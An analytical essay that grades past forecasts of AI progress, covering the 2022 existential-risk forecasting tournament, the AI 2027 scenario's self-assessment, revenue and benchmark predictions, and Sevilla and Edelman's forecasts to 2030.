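The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts about threats to humanity and related trends. It ended a month before ChatGPT came out. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* lists the probabilities that participants gave to four results AI later achieved:

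| Result | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But language models improved faster than expected in all four cases, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Treating them as a single event and using each group's average probability, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, reduces the ratio to about 2.5 to 1. On all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

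LEAP's experts made a similar error at the end of 2025. They predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted in a comment on the article that this was 5 problems out of 15. With so few problems, the model's true success rate could be from about 15% to 60%. The experts' forecast for 2026 was still too low, but the result is too imprecise to tell how much they underestimated AI's programming ability.

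Another group did better over a single year. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast results for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that their median forecast was almost exactly right on two of five tests of AI, too low on two and too high on one. They were unusually optimistic about AI, as half of them expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, but they still underestimated revenue. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only $19 billion.

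### Grading "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project has graded the 2025 predictions in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress went at about 65% of the predicted pace, at which a year of predicted progress takes about a year and a half. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Prediction | Scenario | Actual |
|---|---|---|
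| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall grade depends on the method. Averaging all 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concern computing power, so the team averaged by category instead, which gave a lower score. The predictions scored lowest on how much AI was speeding up research. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a commenter who is apparently one of the graders says this was mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of what the speed-up had been at the start of 2025, not because it had grown slowly since.

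The scenario sets an intelligence explosion in 2027. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the explosion would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team moved that to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff.

In 2021, Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario for the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, and gives three examples of mistakes. American limits on chip exports and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he predicted, and AI propaganda didn't increase as he had expected. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, isn't a neutral judge, since he rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, as Lifland told AXRP.

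### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Elon Musk said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. No Tesla made the trip on time, and hospitals still employ radiologists. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, so Musk was right to expect self-driving cars but expected them too early.

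People have also expected too much of AI's abilities. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as "mostly false". It also records a forecast that gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, but none did.

The Metaculus community has moved its AGI forecasts both earlier and later. In 2020 its median date for AGI was 50 years away, and within about four years it was five years away. According to 80,000 Hours, the dates by which the community saw a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both moved two years later between January 2025 and February 2026. Only 13 months had passed, so the forecast wait for AGI grew. The *AI 2027* team also moved its dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026.

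### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate effects?

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate AI's performance on benchmarks and overestimate its economic effects, but this is only partly true.

| | Forecast too low | Close | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, Mathematical Olympiad, LiveCodeBench Pro, Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified (twice) |
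| Money | Combined revenue of three AI companies | OpenAI's revenue in *AI 2027* | OpenAI's valuation in *AI 2027* |
| Work and society | – | – | Self-driving cars, radiologists, public concern about AI |

Forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on more tests than they have overestimated it. But the largest errors came from people who answered before ChatGPT's release, and those who answered in early 2025 were much closer. An older analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred.

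Revenue is the clearest exception on the economic side, because even optimists about AI underestimated it. "Economic effects" is too broad a category, because customers can pay for AI as soon as it saves them some time, while replacing a driver or a radiologist requires handling every part of the job and persuading regulators that this is safe. Participants in the 2022 tournament expected far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen by 2024 than the world got, which is weak evidence that people overestimate how fast physical technology spreads.

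There are too few cases to establish any of this. The seven tests on which forecasters underestimated AI all reflect improvements in the same kind of AI, and the revenue forecasts cover only three companies. The forecasts about self-driving cars and radiologists are in the table because they are famous failures, and nobody has a complete list of job predictions made in 2016 to compare them with.

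### Sevilla and Edelman's forecast after a year

On Epoch AI's podcast, Edelman suggested looking back after two years to see whether AI had moved faster or slower than their forecast. One year has passed:

| Prediction from September 2025 | By autumn 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue doubles every year until 2030 | OpenAI's roughly tripled | Ahead |
| AI writes most or all code by 2030 | More than 90% of merged code at Anthropic | On course |
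| AI does most of the work on one famous problem by 2030 | Several candidates, some unverified | Ahead if one of them counts |
| Training compute grows 2.5 to 3 times a year and reaches 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 | The largest run may not have grown in a year | Not yet decidable |

According to You and Bye's figures, OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 had already reached the level it would have reached in spring 2027 by doubling every year. One good year doesn't mean revenue will keep doubling until 2030.

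The figure for code that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cites is Anthropic's own, and other firms could lag well behind. It also doesn't show whether engineers still review most code, as Sevilla expected they would.

Edelman thought AI might resolve the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers, by 2030. The 87-year-old problem that AI helped to settle and the Erdős conjecture that it disproved are both less famous. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of a Millennium Prize Problem. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that the company then released hundreds of manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs that a computer can check step by step, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. The Navier–Stokes claim and the results without such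 proofs remain unverified until mathematicians outside the company confirm them.

Training compute is the hardest to judge because companies rarely publish it. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which was released a year earlier, though it was very unsure. If the largest run was still about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10²⁹ by the end of 2030 would take growth of about threefold a year from then on. That is the top of Edelman's range. If the largest run stays that size until the end of 2026, the required rate rises to almost fourfold.

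### What can a short-term record say about 2040?

Checking a forecast early can reveal a wrong assumption before it has much effect. Cotra's error on effective compute was only about threefold after one year, but at the same rates it would exceed 50,000-fold after ten. Someone who rechecked her inputs in 2022 could have corrected the model long before its forecast date. Sevilla and Edelman's dates of 2034 and 2035 can also be checked early, because they depend on how compute grows.

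A forecaster's accuracy over a year or two is less useful for choosing between long-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about risks by 2100. Individual participants also failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Extrapolation works well on such questions, but it can't show whether a trend will still hold in 2038. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

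In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who gave later dates. Lifland and Erdil could agree about every benchmark result next year and still put AGI many years apart, because Erdil thinks these results are weaker evidence of how close AGI is than Lifland does. Accurate predictions of which jobs AI will take over, and when, would be more informative than accurate benchmark predictions, but few people have made any precise enough to score.

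The next questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and the experts on AI gave it 9%. The results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, which is about the time from now until 2035 but several years less than the time until 2040.
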